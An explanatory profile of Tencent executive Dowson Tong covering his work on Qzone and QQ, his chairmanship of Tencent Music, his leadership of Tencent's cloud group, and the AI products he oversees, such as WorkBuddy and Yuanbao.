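# Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng): his career and his role in Tencent's cloud and AI business

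## Who is Dowson Tong, and what did he do before 2018?

Dowson Tong is a senior executive vice president of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat, and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), which sells digital services to businesses. His Chinese name, 汤道生, is spelled Tang Daosheng in Mandarin, Tong Taosang by Tencent, and Tong Tao Sang in announcements by Tencent's music subsidiary. CSIG is one of Tencent's business groups, the large divisions that make up the company, each with its own head. Cloud computing means renting out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Since 2025 Tong has also run several of Tencent's AI products, according to his official Tencent biography, *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)*. Such products are built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to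 interpret and produce language. An agent is software built on such a model that uses tools and data to carry out tasks with several steps.

### Education and first jobs

Tong holds a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan and a master's in electrical engineering from Stanford. Tencent doesn't say when he earned either degree, and dates for his early career are similarly scarce.

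Most public information about his first jobs comes from speaker profiles, which the speaker's own office usually supplies. According to One Giant Leap's *Dowson Tong*, he managed the development and testing of servers and applications at Oracle, the American database company. He also worked at Sendmail, a company built around a widely used program for passing email between machines, where he led the development of "operator-scale" email and messaging systems, which telephone and internet companies run for all their subscribers. This was the closest preparation in his early career for what came next. An operator's mail system has to accept messages at any hour from senders it does not control, store them in a very large number of mailboxes, and lose none of them when a machine fails.

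Tong joined Tencent in 2005, according to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Dowson Tong*. The company was then seven years old and had been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange for about a year.

Martin Lau, now Tencent's president, was another senior hire of 2005 with a confusingly similar education. He also studied at Michigan and Stanford, but he took electrical engineering at both and added an MBA from Northwestern. Lau had been a consultant at McKinsey and then worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs before joining Tencent in February 2005 as chief strategy and investment officer. He became president a year later. Tencent's *Proposed Issue of Senior Notes and Extract of Corporate and Financial Information*, a November 2011 document for bond investors, includes these details. Tong, by contrast, joined as an architect, an engineer who decides how the parts of a large system fit together.

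### Qzone

Tong's first large product at Tencent was the social network Qzone, where he started as a technical architect and went on to lead product development. Users wrote blogs and diaries, uploaded photographs, listened to music, and chose which groups of friends could see their posts. Tencent's *Annual Report 2005* lists Qzone among the "online identities" products the company rolled out that year. Tong joined Tencent at about the same time, so he helped build Qzone from its early days. His official biography credits him only with leading it, not with inventing it.

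By 30 September 2011 Qzone had 536.9 million active accounts, according to Tencent. The company had also built a second network on Qzone's platform. It launched this network for university students in 2008 as Xiaoyou and later opened it to a wider public as Pengyou. Pengyou's members used their real names and could search for one another by employer, industry or education. It had 149.4 million active accounts. Because one person can hold several accounts, each network had fewer users than accounts. The research firm iResearch estimated that the two networks and Tencent's microblog together accounted for 64% of the time Chinese users spent on social networks and social media in September 2011.

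Even so, the load was enormous. When someone opens a friend's page on a service like Qzone, the system has to find the friend's posts and pictures in storage, check which of them the visitor may see, and assemble the page quickly. No single machine can do that for hundreds of millions of accounts. Engineers have to divide the data among many machines, keep copies in case one breaks, and design the system so that they can add machines as the user base grows without redesigning it each time. In its 2011 document, Tencent described servers and routers spread across China in a system designed for "scalability and reliability", and said it believed it was running one of the country's largest cloud computing infrastructures. That was the company's own estimate, written for prospective lenders. The document also shows that Tencent was operating cloud-like systems for its own products well before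 cloud services became Tong's main job.

### QQ and the Social Network Group

Tencent launched QQ as a free instant-messaging program in February 1999, long before Tong joined the company. The QQ window came to give users access to nearly all of Tencent's other products, including email, Qzone, Pengyou and the microblog.

Tencent's messaging service was larger still, with more than 710 million active accounts at the end of September 2011 and a peak of 145.4 million, or about one in five, online at once during that quarter. Messaging also poses a somewhat different problem from a network of personal pages, because the system must hold a live connection to every logged-in user, track which server each one is connected to, and pass messages between them almost instantly. A stalled chat is close to useless, so delays matter more than they do when loading a page.

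Tong became responsible for QQ only in May 2012, so the 2011 figures for QQ describe a service built under other executives. In November 2011, the founder Zhang Zhidong had overall responsibility for the messaging platform's technology, and another executive, Xiong Minghua, oversaw the messaging and email teams. From May 2012, Tong was in charge of a group of product lines that included QQ messaging, Qzone, the streaming service QQ Music and Tencent's cloud services. He had already been working on Qzone during its years of growth to 2011.

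Tong was president of the Social Network Group (SNG), the division that ran QQ and Qzone. According to One Giant Leap's profile, he was responsible for the development strategy of QQ, the social networking platforms, paid extras and the "open platforms" for outside developers. He probably became president in May 2012, when these products came under him, but neither that profile nor the one from Singapore FinTech Festival gives a date for the title. His earlier promotions, from architect to head of Qzone's development, are also undated. He remained president until Tencent dissolved SNG in its 2018 reorganisation and put him in charge of CSIG.

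In 2021 Tencent claimed 595 million monthly users for QQ, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Tencent Music gets new CEO as Cussion Pang takes new role* (2021). WeChat had passed a billion by then. The 2011 and 2021 counts for QQ may not use the same definition of an active user, and Tong had left the social networks more than two years before the later count, so comparing them is weak evidence of how well he ran them. The figures do suggest that QQ was no longer the centre of Tencent, as it had been when he took it on.

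### How the networks earned money

Advertising brought in only 7.0% of Tencent's revenue in 2010. The company gave away its basic service and charged a great many users small amounts for extras. A user could buy clothes and hairstyles for an avatar (a cartoon figure that represented them in chats and games), pay a monthly fee for privileges in QQ, or subscribe to premium features in Qzone.

Users paid mostly with Q-Coins, a prepaid credit. Tencent sold Q-Coin cards in bulk to distributors, who supplied about 500,000 outlets such as newsstands, internet cafes and convenience stores. Each card carried a code and password that the buyer entered to top up an online account. Teenagers with cash but no bank card could therefore buy virtual items such as hats, and Tencent received the money before users spent the credit.

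Tencent reported income from social networks, memberships and avatars as community value-added services. The table lists it with the company's other main sources of revenue.

| Source of revenue | 2010, RMB million | Share of total | First nine months of 2011, RMB million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online games | 9,509.7 | 48.4% | 11,363.5 | 55.2% |
| Community value-added services | 5,972.6 | 30.4% | 5,277.5 | 25.7% |
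| Mobile and telecommunications services | 2,715.9 | 13.8% | 2,416.5 | 11.7% |
| Online advertising | 1,372.5 | 7.0% | 1,393.8 | 6.8% |

The community business had revenue of about US$936 million in 2010 at the document's exchange rate. Its share then fell because games grew faster. In the first nine months of 2011, average monthly revenue was about 18% higher than in 2010 for the community business and about 59% higher for games. The revenue split understates the social products' value to Tencent, because the company marketed its paid services mainly through its own platforms, and the huge number of QQ users made those services easy to sell.

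According to Tong's biography, he also led performance advertising, in which advertisers pay for results such as clicks. The biography doesn't date this work, but he still shares responsibility for Tencent's advertising and marketing services.

### Opening the platform

By 2011 Tencent was letting other companies build on its networks through application programming interfaces, which are published commands that outside programs use to request data or actions from a service. An independent studio could offer a game inside Qzone, where players already had friends, and a website could add a button for readers to share articles on Qzone. In September 2011 Tencent extended the idea to QQ with Q+, which gave users of the messaging program access to outside applications.

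Developers reached an audience they could not have assembled alone. Tencent could give its users more to do without making all of it, and it also earned revenue. In 2011, a growing part of Qzone's income came from items sold through outside applications. However, Tencent warned its bond investors that its legal liability for other firms' services and content on its platforms was uncertain.

Qzone and QQ had served individuals, but with the open platform Tong's division also had to serve businesses, which depended on Tencent's systems to reach their own users. It is hard to tell how far he was personally behind the policy. Tencent presented it in 2011 as a company-wide strategy, covering search and e-commerce as well as the social products. In its profile of Tong, One Giant Leap lists the open platforms among his duties as president of SNG but doesn't say that he started them.

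### Chairman of Tencent Music

Tong's other large role before 2018 was in music. In 2016 Tencent merged its streaming service QQ Music and its karaoke app WeSing with China Music Corporation, which owned the rival services Kugou and Kuwo. Tong became chairman of the new company, Tencent Music Entertainment Group. He was a natural choice because he had overseen QQ Music since 2012. Music Business Worldwide reported that Tencent Music credited him with an integral role in the merger, but the company said this when he left, and companies tend to be generous in such statements.

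As chairman of Tencent Music, Tong led the board, while Cussion Pang, chief executive since July 2016, ran the company from day to day. Tong was still chairman when the company listed its shares in New York in December 2018. Tencent kept control, and four of the ten directors at the time of the listing were Tencent executives, including Tong and Lau.

Tencent Music, which he chaired, had a reputation for putting pressure on its competitors. It had bought master licences for China from many of the large record labels, so other services had to get the labels' music through it. According to Caixin's *Tencent Music Chairman Resigns Amid China’s Anti-Monopoly Crackdown* (2021), competitors complained, and the antitrust regulator reportedly opened an investigation into the deals with Universal, Sony and Warner. The regulator dropped the case after Tencent Music changed its practices and stopped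 renewing such agreements. The company said publicly that it stopped because the licences cost too much and took too long to manage.

Tong left Tencent Music on 15 April 2021. He stepped down as chairman, as head of the board's compensation committee and as a director or officer of the company's affiliates, according to Reuters' *Tencent Music appoints new CEO, chairman* (2021). Pang succeeded him as executive chairman. The new chief executive was Zhu Liang, who had managed QQ Music from 2014 to 2016 and later oversaw QQ and Qzone. Tong had once been in charge of all three products.

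His reason for leaving is not on record, and the board gave none when it thanked him for his "distinguished leadership". Caixin reported the reshuffle in the context of Chinese regulators' campaign against large internet companies, which had brought Alibaba a $2.8 billion fine only days before, and described Tencent Music as trying to reposition itself after the accusations of monopoly. This plausibly explains why the company wanted new leadership, but nothing in the account ties Tong's own resignation to the regulator. He had by then been running CSIG for two and a half years, and wanting to give up a second job would explain the move equally well. He did not stay on as an ordinary director either. Tencent Music's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2022), published that November, does not list him as a board member.

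## How did he come to run Tencent's cloud business, and what became of it?

Tong took over Tencent's cloud business in a reorganisation that abolished his previous job. On 30 September 2018 Tencent announced that it would cut its business groups from seven to six, in its first company-wide overhaul since 2012. Four groups continued: Corporate Development, Interactive Entertainment (which makes games), Technology Engineering, and Weixin (which runs WeChat). Tencent dissolved Tong's Social Network Group, the Mobile Internet Group and the Online Media Group. Their teams and businesses moved to other parts of the company, Asia Times reported.

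Two new groups took their place. The Platform and Content Group received the social networks (including QQ and Qzone), the mobile and media products, and the games group's animation and film operations. CSIG combined cloud computing with online education, health care, transport and mapping, according to Caixin's *Tencent Refocuses on Business Customers in Major Overhaul* (2018). Tong therefore gave up the consumer products he had run for years and took charge of services for businesses.

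Tencent called this new field the industrial internet, meaning the sale of digital services to industries such as finance, health care and retail. The term goes back to a 2012 report by General Electric. In the announcement by Tencent (2018), Pony Ma, the chairman and chief executive, said Tencent had connected users to services in the first stage of the internet. In the second, it would help companies in other industries reach those users.

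### Why Tencent reorganised

Ma had been saying since late 2017 that the company should pay more attention to business clients, but the matter became urgent in 2018. Growth in games revenue slowed to 6% in the second quarter, the lowest in three years. Regulators worried about children's addiction to games had announced a cap on new releases, and Tencent had to put off charging players for one of its most popular titles. The company reported its first quarterly fall in profit in 13 years. Companies Tencent had invested in were also losing value on the stock market. By early October, Tencent's own shares had dropped more than 30% from their January peak, a loss of HK$1.5 trillion (about US$192 billion) in market value.

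ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was drawing users away from Tencent with news and short videos chosen by algorithm, and South China Morning Post's *Tencent restructures with eye on industrial internet as gaming business slows* linked the merger of Tencent's social and media divisions to that threat. In cloud computing, Tencent trailed Alibaba, which had started about two years earlier. Alibaba held 45% of the Chinese market in 2017 and Tencent held 10%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Caixin.

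Tencent's 2012 structure made it harder to catch up. It had let the company launch products quickly, but its units shared too little technology and data, according to co-founder Zhang Zhidong. Such divisions affect a bank that wants storage, security and video from one supplier far more than they affect a QQ user. Tencent therefore also created a committee to coordinate research and development across the groups. Tong now jointly oversees Tencent's Technology Committee, according to his Tencent biography.

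### Why Tong

Tong was an obvious candidate because he had been in charge of Tencent's cloud services since 2012. The cloud business had grown out of the social networks. Tong (2022) wrote in *Tencent Cloud and Smart Industries Group CEO on the Business Growth*, an essay on its history, that Tencent first offered cloud services in 2010 to partners on the QQ open platform. It opened the service to the public in 2013 as Tencent Cloud. Early customers included the social app Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili, both growing very fast.

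Many of Tencent Cloud's senior executives had worked on QQ, including Qiu Yuepeng, who became the unit's president in 2014, according to Lu, in *Tencent names new cloud COO*. None of these accounts explicitly places Tencent Cloud inside SNG, but it very probably belonged there, because Tong supervised it, QQ people ran it and its first customers arrived through QQ's platform. If so, in 2018 Tong kept a business he already knew and lost the larger one in the same group.

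### Expansion and its critics

CSIG started far behind Alibaba. Tencent's cloud revenue in 2018 was 9.1 billion yuan, against Alibaba's 21.36 billion, according to Caixin's *Why Tencent Wants a Lift in Corporate Cloud Customers* (2019). In the second half of that year, Tencent had 11.8% of the Chinese market and Alibaba had 42.9%. The gap had narrowed from 38 percentage points in the first half of 2017 to 31, mostly because Alibaba's share fell. CSIG existed for only the last three months of that period, so it can have contributed little to the change.

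By mid-2019 Tencent Cloud had sales teams in every Chinese province and more than 6,000 corporate clients, most of them in consumer businesses such as games, video and e-commerce. It planned to attract companies by offering them access to Tencent's audience. A games company that rented servers from Tencent Cloud, for example, also got help marketing and distributing its games on Tencent's other platforms. Local governments were moving services online but had little experience of persuading the public to use them, and Tencent hoped to provide that expertise too.

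Competitors saw weaknesses in this. The chief executive of another cloud provider told Caixin that some companies didn't want to use Tencent Cloud but were "afraid to lose that traffic". If so, Tencent was winning some contracts because it controlled an audience, not because of the quality of its cloud. An executive at a second provider thought the strategy was sound but the reorganisation was half-finished. He said almost every corporate client in China was already on WeChat, but WeChat remained very independent and was wary of working with Tencent's other products. Both critics had an interest in talking Tencent down, but the second had a point, because the 2018 plan left the Weixin group unchanged.

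A broader doubt was whether a company built on serving individuals was suited to serving businesses. *腾讯智慧出行* (王, 赵 and colleagues, 2024), a business-school case on Tencent's transport division, describes how Tong addressed the question at a Peking University event in April 2021. He said Tencent should move with the market, compete where it was strong, and choose carefully what to do and what to leave alone. According to the case, the two kinds of business have different customers and needs but draw on some of the same basic abilities. Tong's answer was fairly general and did not specify what Tencent should leave alone, which the company settled a year later.

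In 2020, as the pandemic pushed more work online, Tencent said it would invest 500 billion yuan over five years, mainly in cloud computing, AI, data centres, security and related technology.

Video was the clearest case of Tencent applying its consumer experience to business. Tong wrote that the French drug company Sanofi talks to doctors using Tencent's video-conferencing service, Tencent Meeting, and its international version, VooV Meeting. Tencent also sells the underlying technology to companies that want live video in their own products. GE Healthcare used it for remote ultrasound, in which an operator examines the patient in a clinic while a specialist elsewhere watches the images with a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. On a results call in March 2026, Tencent's management said that Tencent Meeting led its category in China in both usage and revenue, but gave no figures for either.

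### The reorganisation of May 2021

On 14 May 2021, a month after Tong left Tencent Music, CSIG announced its first major change of management. Tong became chief executive, according to 勃潺's *腾讯To B业务构架再升级* (2021). But Lu wrote that he "remains CEO", and the Peking University case calls him chief executive from 2018 onwards. The Org's *Dowson Tong*, a profile written while he still chaired Tencent Music, gives his title as president of CSIG. Most likely, he already headed the group and only his title changed in 2021.

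The changes below him had more practical effect. Qiu became chief operating officer, reporting to Tong. He kept the cloud business and took on sales, quality and operations across the group. Separate presidents took over retail, transport and security. Tencent also hired Li Qiang, who had run SAP, the German software company, in China, to lead its work with manufacturers and service companies. Li had spent more than 20 years in information technology and knew commercial software well, which was valuable in a group led largely by people from QQ. A new regional department sought customers outside the biggest cities, and another managed how the group divided its resources.

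Lu attributed the shake-up to fierce competition. Chinese spending on rented computing power and storage reached US$3.5 billion in the last quarter of 2020, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent led the market. Huawei's cloud business had doubled during the first three quarters of that year.

### His part in security

Tong is responsible for security because his group sells it. From May 2021, Ding Ke was president of Tencent Security and ran the security business within CSIG. Tencent Security finds weaknesses in software, detects intruders, and protects networks and data. In the summer of 2022, Tencent launched EdgeOne for customers abroad. It combines protection against attacks, a web application firewall and network traffic control in one service, so customers don't have to manage each separately.

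It is less clear which security teams moved into CSIG in 2018. 王 and colleagues list network and information security among the technologies the new group was to build on, but they do not name the teams. Ding's own involvement dates back to at least 2017, when he took part in a security summit as a Tencent vice president, according to Mitnick Security's *CSS2017 focus on the new path of security under the open cooperation*.

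Other executives held Tencent's older security posts. Yang Yong was general manager of the company's Security Platform Department and a vice president of Tencent Cloud, according to *Yong Yang*, a speaker profile from the HITB security conference. Guo Kaitian has overseen information security since 2007, along with legal affairs, public policy and many other areas, according to HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. No source shows Tong in a security post before he led CSIG, and One Giant Leap's account of his earlier jobs mentions none.

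### The retreat from low-value work

In 2022 Tencent changed its strategy for the cloud business. Until then it had often acted as an integrator, a contractor that builds a complete system to a customer's requirements, using other companies' products where needed. This work brings in a lot of revenue but little profit, because much of the money goes to suppliers and each project needs a lot of labour that can't be reused. Late that year, Tong announced at a company conference that Tencent would become "a platform that can be integrated instead of acting as an integrator", as The Star's *Tencent cloud group eyes transformation* (2022) reported. Tencent would supply its own products for other firms to build into systems.

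Martin Lau, Tencent's president, was blunter in March 2026. He said on the results call that Tencent Cloud had put revenue growth first, "somewhat misguided by other industry participants", according to Moomoo's machine-made transcript, *Tencent Q4 2025 earnings conference call*. The company then "aggressively" cut back reselling and customised projects. This held back growth for several quarters, but the cloud business, which had made significant losses in earlier years, broke even in 2024.

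Lau was in effect admitting that part of the early expansion had been a mistake. Tong led the group while it chased revenue and when it stopped. He was the public face of the change in 2022, but Lau presented it as the company's decision, and it isn't known who proposed it.

### The first full-year profit

Tencent Cloud made its first substantial annual profit in 2025. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists "profit at scale" for the unit among that year's achievements, and Caixin's *Tencent Profit Rises 16% as Overseas Games, Cloud Gain Traction* (2026) calls it the unit's first large-scale profit. Adjusted operating profit, which leaves out certain costs and gains, was 5 billion yuan. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* gives the same figure.

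Tencent credited companies' demand for AI computing, a larger share of sales from ready-made software and developer tools, and cheaper supply. Lau added that prices had recently improved, especially for ordinary processors. Tencent made the profit even though a shortage of AI chips had limited what it could rent to outside customers.

The 5 billion yuan is only about 1.8% of Tencent's adjusted operating profit of 280.7 billion. It is also hard to check, because the annual results include cloud revenue and profit in a larger segment, FinTech and Business Services, without reporting them separately. That segment had revenue of 229.4 billion yuan. Sun (2026), in *Tencent Cloud Achieves Scaled Profitability for First Time in 2025*, asks whether a gross margin of 51% can last as computing costs rise and customers look harder at what they get for their money. But that margin covers the whole segment,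 including payments, loans and wealth management, so it is weak evidence about the cloud business. Cloud growth is also unclear. Revenue from business services rose by 22% in the last quarter of 2025, but that revenue includes fees from online shops on WeChat.

### Business abroad

Tencent Cloud had been building partner networks in Asia, Europe and the Americas since 2016, two years before CSIG existed. These networks served Chinese companies going abroad and foreign companies entering China. In 2021 Tencent Cloud opened six data centres in Bangkok, Frankfurt, Hong Kong, Jakarta, Tokyo and São Paulo.

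Tong later explained the appeal of foreign markets to Deng in *Tencent counts on AI boom, video gaming power to lift cloud business*. He said Tencent's domestic customers were expanding overseas and wanted to take its services with them, and that AI products already used in mainland China had matured enough to sell elsewhere. One example was the digital human, an animated figure made partly with video game techniques, which companies in Asia were using as a newsreader, sales representative or customer service agent. Deng counted Tencent among China's top three cloud providers but described it as a relatively small player in the world market, where Amazon and Microsoft together held more than half.

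Tencent says its overseas cloud business has grown fast since then. According to Sun, its number of overseas cloud customers doubled in 2025. In June 2026 Tencent Cloud (2026) reported "high double-digit growth" for the international business, which Poshu Yeung heads. *腾讯汤道生：过去一年，腾讯云海外AI需求实现三位数增长* (韦, 2026) reports that Tong told a company conference on 29 October 2026 that overseas demand for Tencent's AI services had grown by a triple-digit percentage in a year. Over the same year Tencent opened or enlarged data centres in Frankfurt, Malaysia, Mexico, Osaka, Riyadh and Thailand.

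The physical network is easier to compare over time. In December 2022 Tong said Tencent had more than a million servers, about half of them for its own services, and in October 2026 he said it had more than two million. But the reported number of locations fell. In 2022 he counted 26 geographic areas and 70 availability zones, which are sites kept separate so that a failure at one does not stop the others. In June 2026 there were 23 regions and 66 zones, even after the additions in Frankfurt, Riyadh and Osaka. Tencent may have closed or merged some sites, or changed how it counts them. Tong gave no starting figure for the triple-digit rise in AI demand, and demand can more than double from a low base without adding much revenue.

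## What does he run in AI today?

Tong runs several of Tencent's best-known AI products, but another part of the company makes the models behind them.

### His remit

Tong moved from consumer products to business services in 2018. Since 2025 he has again been responsible for some consumer products, in addition to CSIG and the duties he shares for the Technology Committee and advertising. Tencent lists five: the chatbot Yuanbao, QQ Browser, Sogou Input Method (software for typing Chinese), ima (an AI tool for searching and organising notes and files) and Tencent Docs (online documents and spreadsheets). The company also credits him with "spearheading" WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work.

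Tencent moved Yuanbao into CSIG in early 2025 to improve how it developed and ran the product, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push*. The Tencent Docs team seems to have returned to CSIG about a year later, since Tong has written that it came back just as WorkBuddy needed more investment.

The major exception is WeChat, which has its own AI assistant, Xiaowei, outside Tong's remit. When a reporter asked him in October 2026 whether Tencent's teams were working without coordination, Tong said WeChat had good reason to take its own approach because it served more than a billion people and couldn't afford to give them all a model as large as the ones WorkBuddy uses.

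Tencent may soon change how it divides these responsibilities. Caixin reported that on 11 November 2026 Pony Ma told staff the company "must push organisational change further" to adapt to a new battlefield. By early December there was no public sign that Tong's job had changed.

### Who makes the models

Yao Shunyu leads the work on Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of large language models. Yao earned a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on its agent products Operator and Deep Research. He is also known for ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning about a task and acting on it.

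Yao reports to Martin Lau and Lu Shan, not to Tong. On 17 December 2025 Tencent made Yao chief AI scientist in the chief executive's office, under Lau. He also became head of the new AI infrastructure and large language model departments, where he reports to Lu, president of the Technology Engineering Group, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

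Yao's responsibilities have grown since. In March 2026 Tencent closed its AI Lab, which dated from 2016, and moved some of the staff to his team, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). In July it merged its language department with the one for multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. Yao runs the combined Foundation Model Department. That November, the technology site IT之家 still listed the same two reporting lines in *腾讯姚顺雨谈“AI模型公司护城河”* (2026).

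Tong's products are among Hunyuan's main users, so the two men depend on each other. Tong calls their way of working "co-design". He said in June 2026 that a team building an AI product has to align the product, the model, the evaluation and the data. For a chatbot, that would mean deciding what a good answer looks like, finding a way to score answers, and collecting training data that teaches the model to produce good ones. He later wrote that when model and product teams work apart, the result is a "separation of soul and body".

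Tong gives Yao much of the credit for this. He said Hunyuan's developers had paid attention to benchmarks, the public tests that companies use to rank models, before Yao came. Yao made users' experience of the products the main measure, according to Jiemian's *对话腾讯汤道生* (June 2026). Tong also admitted that much of the earlier training data was "not of high quality", as gmt8press (2026) reported.

### WorkBuddy

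WorkBuddy grew out of a business that Tencent nearly gave up. Tong told the story in *和AI一起长跑* ("Running a long race with AI"), an August 2026 essay in Tencent's internal magazine. Yangtse Evening Post's *腾讯汤道生谈AI长跑* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

Years earlier, Tencent Cloud had bought coding.net, a service where programmers store their code and automatically test and release new versions. The service lost money for a long time because individual developers wouldn't pay for such tools. When Tencent was cutting costs, CSIG shut many loss-making software products and at one point meant to spend less on developer tools too. Tong wrote that it "fortunately" did not cut this project.

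Language models then turned out to be good at programming. In 2024 the team launched CodeBuddy, an AI coding assistant, and earned some revenue by installing it on customers' own systems. By the end of 2025 models could work on programming tasks for long stretches, and the share of Tencent's code written by AI rose sharply. In early 2026 the team built WorkBuddy, which puts a simpler interface on CodeBuddy's foundations for people who don't program. The Tencent Docs team supplied the document editing that WorkBuddy badly needed.

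Tong wrote that the team had not planned early for office agents, so his own contribution is hard to measure. He led the group that almost shrank the project and then kept it, and he backed it once it took off. Wang Huixing, Tencent Cloud's chief technology officer, runs the product directly. In April 2026 Tencent Cloud put him in charge of a new department for CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, DoNews reported.

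Early in 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, set off a craze in China known as "raising lobsters". Another Tencent team used it to build QClaw, an agent that users can instruct through WeChat. In July Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into Wang's department but kept the product running, according to IT之家's *腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw两款AI产品团队* (2026). WorkBuddy had released its own phone app two days before the notice of the move.

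#### How the team works

WorkBuddy's developers released more than forty versions in the first three months, or about one every two days. AI wrote nearly all the code. People and AI worked out changes together during the day, and the AI continued with long jobs overnight.

Tong described in June how this changes software development. Previously, a product manager wrote a specification, which went to designers, then programmers, then testers. WorkBuddy's small teams combine these roles. Members spend less time typing code and more time describing what they want and how the system should fit together. They also decide at the start how they will test the result. Experienced engineers still matter because AI-written code may not handle very large numbers of users, a problem Tencent's staff have dealt with for years.

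By October he was also talking about the drawbacks. AI had made code easier to write, but combining the changes from teams working in parallel into one working version took a lot of effort. One team might be responsible for the left side of the screen, another for the viewing and editing area on the right, and a third for the input box at the bottom. If all three kept changing things, they could "trample" one another, and users would find any inconsistencies that Tencent missed. He wanted better tools for merging code and more attention to overall design, and said that nobody yet had a clear "recipe" for organising such teams.

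#### How many people use it

Tencent gave these figures for WorkBuddy at its conference on 29 October 2026, as reported in Jiemian's second interview with Tong:

| Measure | Tencent's figure |
|---|---|
| Major versions in seven months | 100 |
| Task requests in seven months | 9 billion |
| Industries using the business edition | More than 50 |
| Share of China's 500 largest companies | 50% |
| Share of China's 100 largest companies | 60% |
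| Skills available | More than 200,000 |

A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Nine billion requests in seven months is roughly 43 million a day, which is a lot for a new office product. But Tencent didn't report how many people made them, and a company can count as a customer however many of its employees use WorkBuddy. The figures also don't include how many customers pay.

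Outside opinion of WorkBuddy is limited but favourable. Caixin's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (2026) describes it as an early leader among office agents in China. Tong said it was in a "relatively leading position" in a market that had only just begun.

At the same conference he launched Buddy One, a package that links WorkBuddy with Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting and ima through shared accounts and usage credits. He did so partly to address the complaint that Tencent has too many AI products. He said that if people come to prefer holding meetings inside WorkBuddy, Tencent can decide whether the separate meeting app is still worth maintaining.

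### Yuanbao

Yuanbao, Tencent's AI chatbot for consumers, has had a harder time. In 2025 Tencent built it around a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, while continuing to develop its own model, Hunyuan. Yuanbao also had to compete with ByteDance's fast-growing chatbot, Doubao. Tong wrote that Yuanbao had been under enormous pressure to add users over the previous year.

Tong said that by early June 2026 Tencent had moved about 80% of users of its Yuanbao chatbot to Hy3, the new version of its Hunyuan model, and that more users were coming back as a result. Tencent had released only a preview of Hy3 at that point, so Yuanbao was an early test of the rebuilt model. In August he reported better search results, higher retention and lower running costs per unit of use, but gave no figures.

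His modest plan for Yuanbao is to make it a "question-and-answer product" again. He thinks users care most about getting accurate, up-to-date answers from trustworthy sources. He disagreed with the many people in the industry who thought the contest between chatbots was over, arguing that people will always need to look things up and will move to a product that answers better. He wrote that Yuanbao still had a good chance to "overtake", which implied that it was behind. Even if it stays behind, some of the work has been useful elsewhere, because WorkBuddy now uses the systems that Yuanbao's team built for running experiments, scoring answers and learning from feedback.

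### Was Tencent slow?

On 5 June 2026, Tong asked Yao on stage whether he thought Tencent really was slow in AI, the standard criticism of the company, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*. TMTPost reported that Tong himself accepted the criticism that day, saying that a complex company has fast and slow business lines and some failures.

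He replied in the August essay, which he said he had written together with AI. He admitted that it was impossible not to feel some anxiety when competitors were getting more publicity and business customers were noticing. But he compared the development of large language models to a marathon in which the runners had perhaps finished the first kilometre. He said endurance would matter more than an early start because the products, the business models and the division of profits were all still unsettled.

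His main evidence was the history of mobile devices. Nintendo released the Game Boy in the late 1980s and Apple released its Newton handheld in the early 1990s, but the iPhone and Android later combined the functions of the earlier devices and spread them around the world. Nokia, Motorola and BlackBerry all started early and fell behind. The comparison supports only half of his case. It shows that an early start doesn't guarantee success, but Apple also started early, and by the time the iPhone succeeded it had more than a decade of experiments behind it, experience that a late starter would still have to get.

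The essay's second argument is stronger. Tong accepted that Tencent must keep investing in models, but said that judging the company by models alone was too narrow, just as phone makers were not the only winners of the mobile era. He called Tencent's many existing products its "thickest" card. They give an AI system context, such as the documents a person is working on, and tasks that people already want done. Yao made a similar argument in November. He said an assistant inside WeChat that knew a user's friends and plans would be hard to replace, even with a cleverer model. His example is awkward for Tong, who doesn't run WeChat, the product with the richest context.

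#### Scarce computing power

Tong attributes the delays to a shortage of computing power, which he said had held back both Hunyuan's training and the products. In June he said Tencent had rationed computing power for two or three years, putting training Hunyuan and running WeChat, Tencent Meeting and Yuanbao ahead of renting AI chips to cloud customers. He hoped more Chinese-made chips would arrive in the second half of 2026, at least for running finished models. He said Tencent wouldn't design its own chips, because a new design doesn't create more factory capacity.

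Tencent was by then spending heavily to catch up. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure rose 176% from a year earlier to 52.8 billion yuan, about a quarter of its revenue, and most of the increase went to AI computing, according to Jiemian's *汤道生回应腾讯做AI慢了* (2026).

The chip shortage was surely real, but it can't fully explain Tencent's problems. It would explain a lag behind Alibaba or ByteDance only if Tencent had a worse shortage than they did, and Tong made no such comparison. It also doesn't explain the poor training data or the attention to benchmarks, which he had admitted in June. Ma was franker about the company as a whole. He told shareholders in May that Tencent's early AI abilities had not been outstanding. He said that a year earlier Tencent thought it had boarded the boat, then found that it leaked, according to IT之家's *汤道生内部长文回应腾讯AI慢了* (2026).

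#### The models compared

Tencent was behind in images and video. As of August 2026, it had not released a new multimodal model since November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*. Its video model couldn't generate matching sound and pictures in one step, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Kling AI had all managed it that year.

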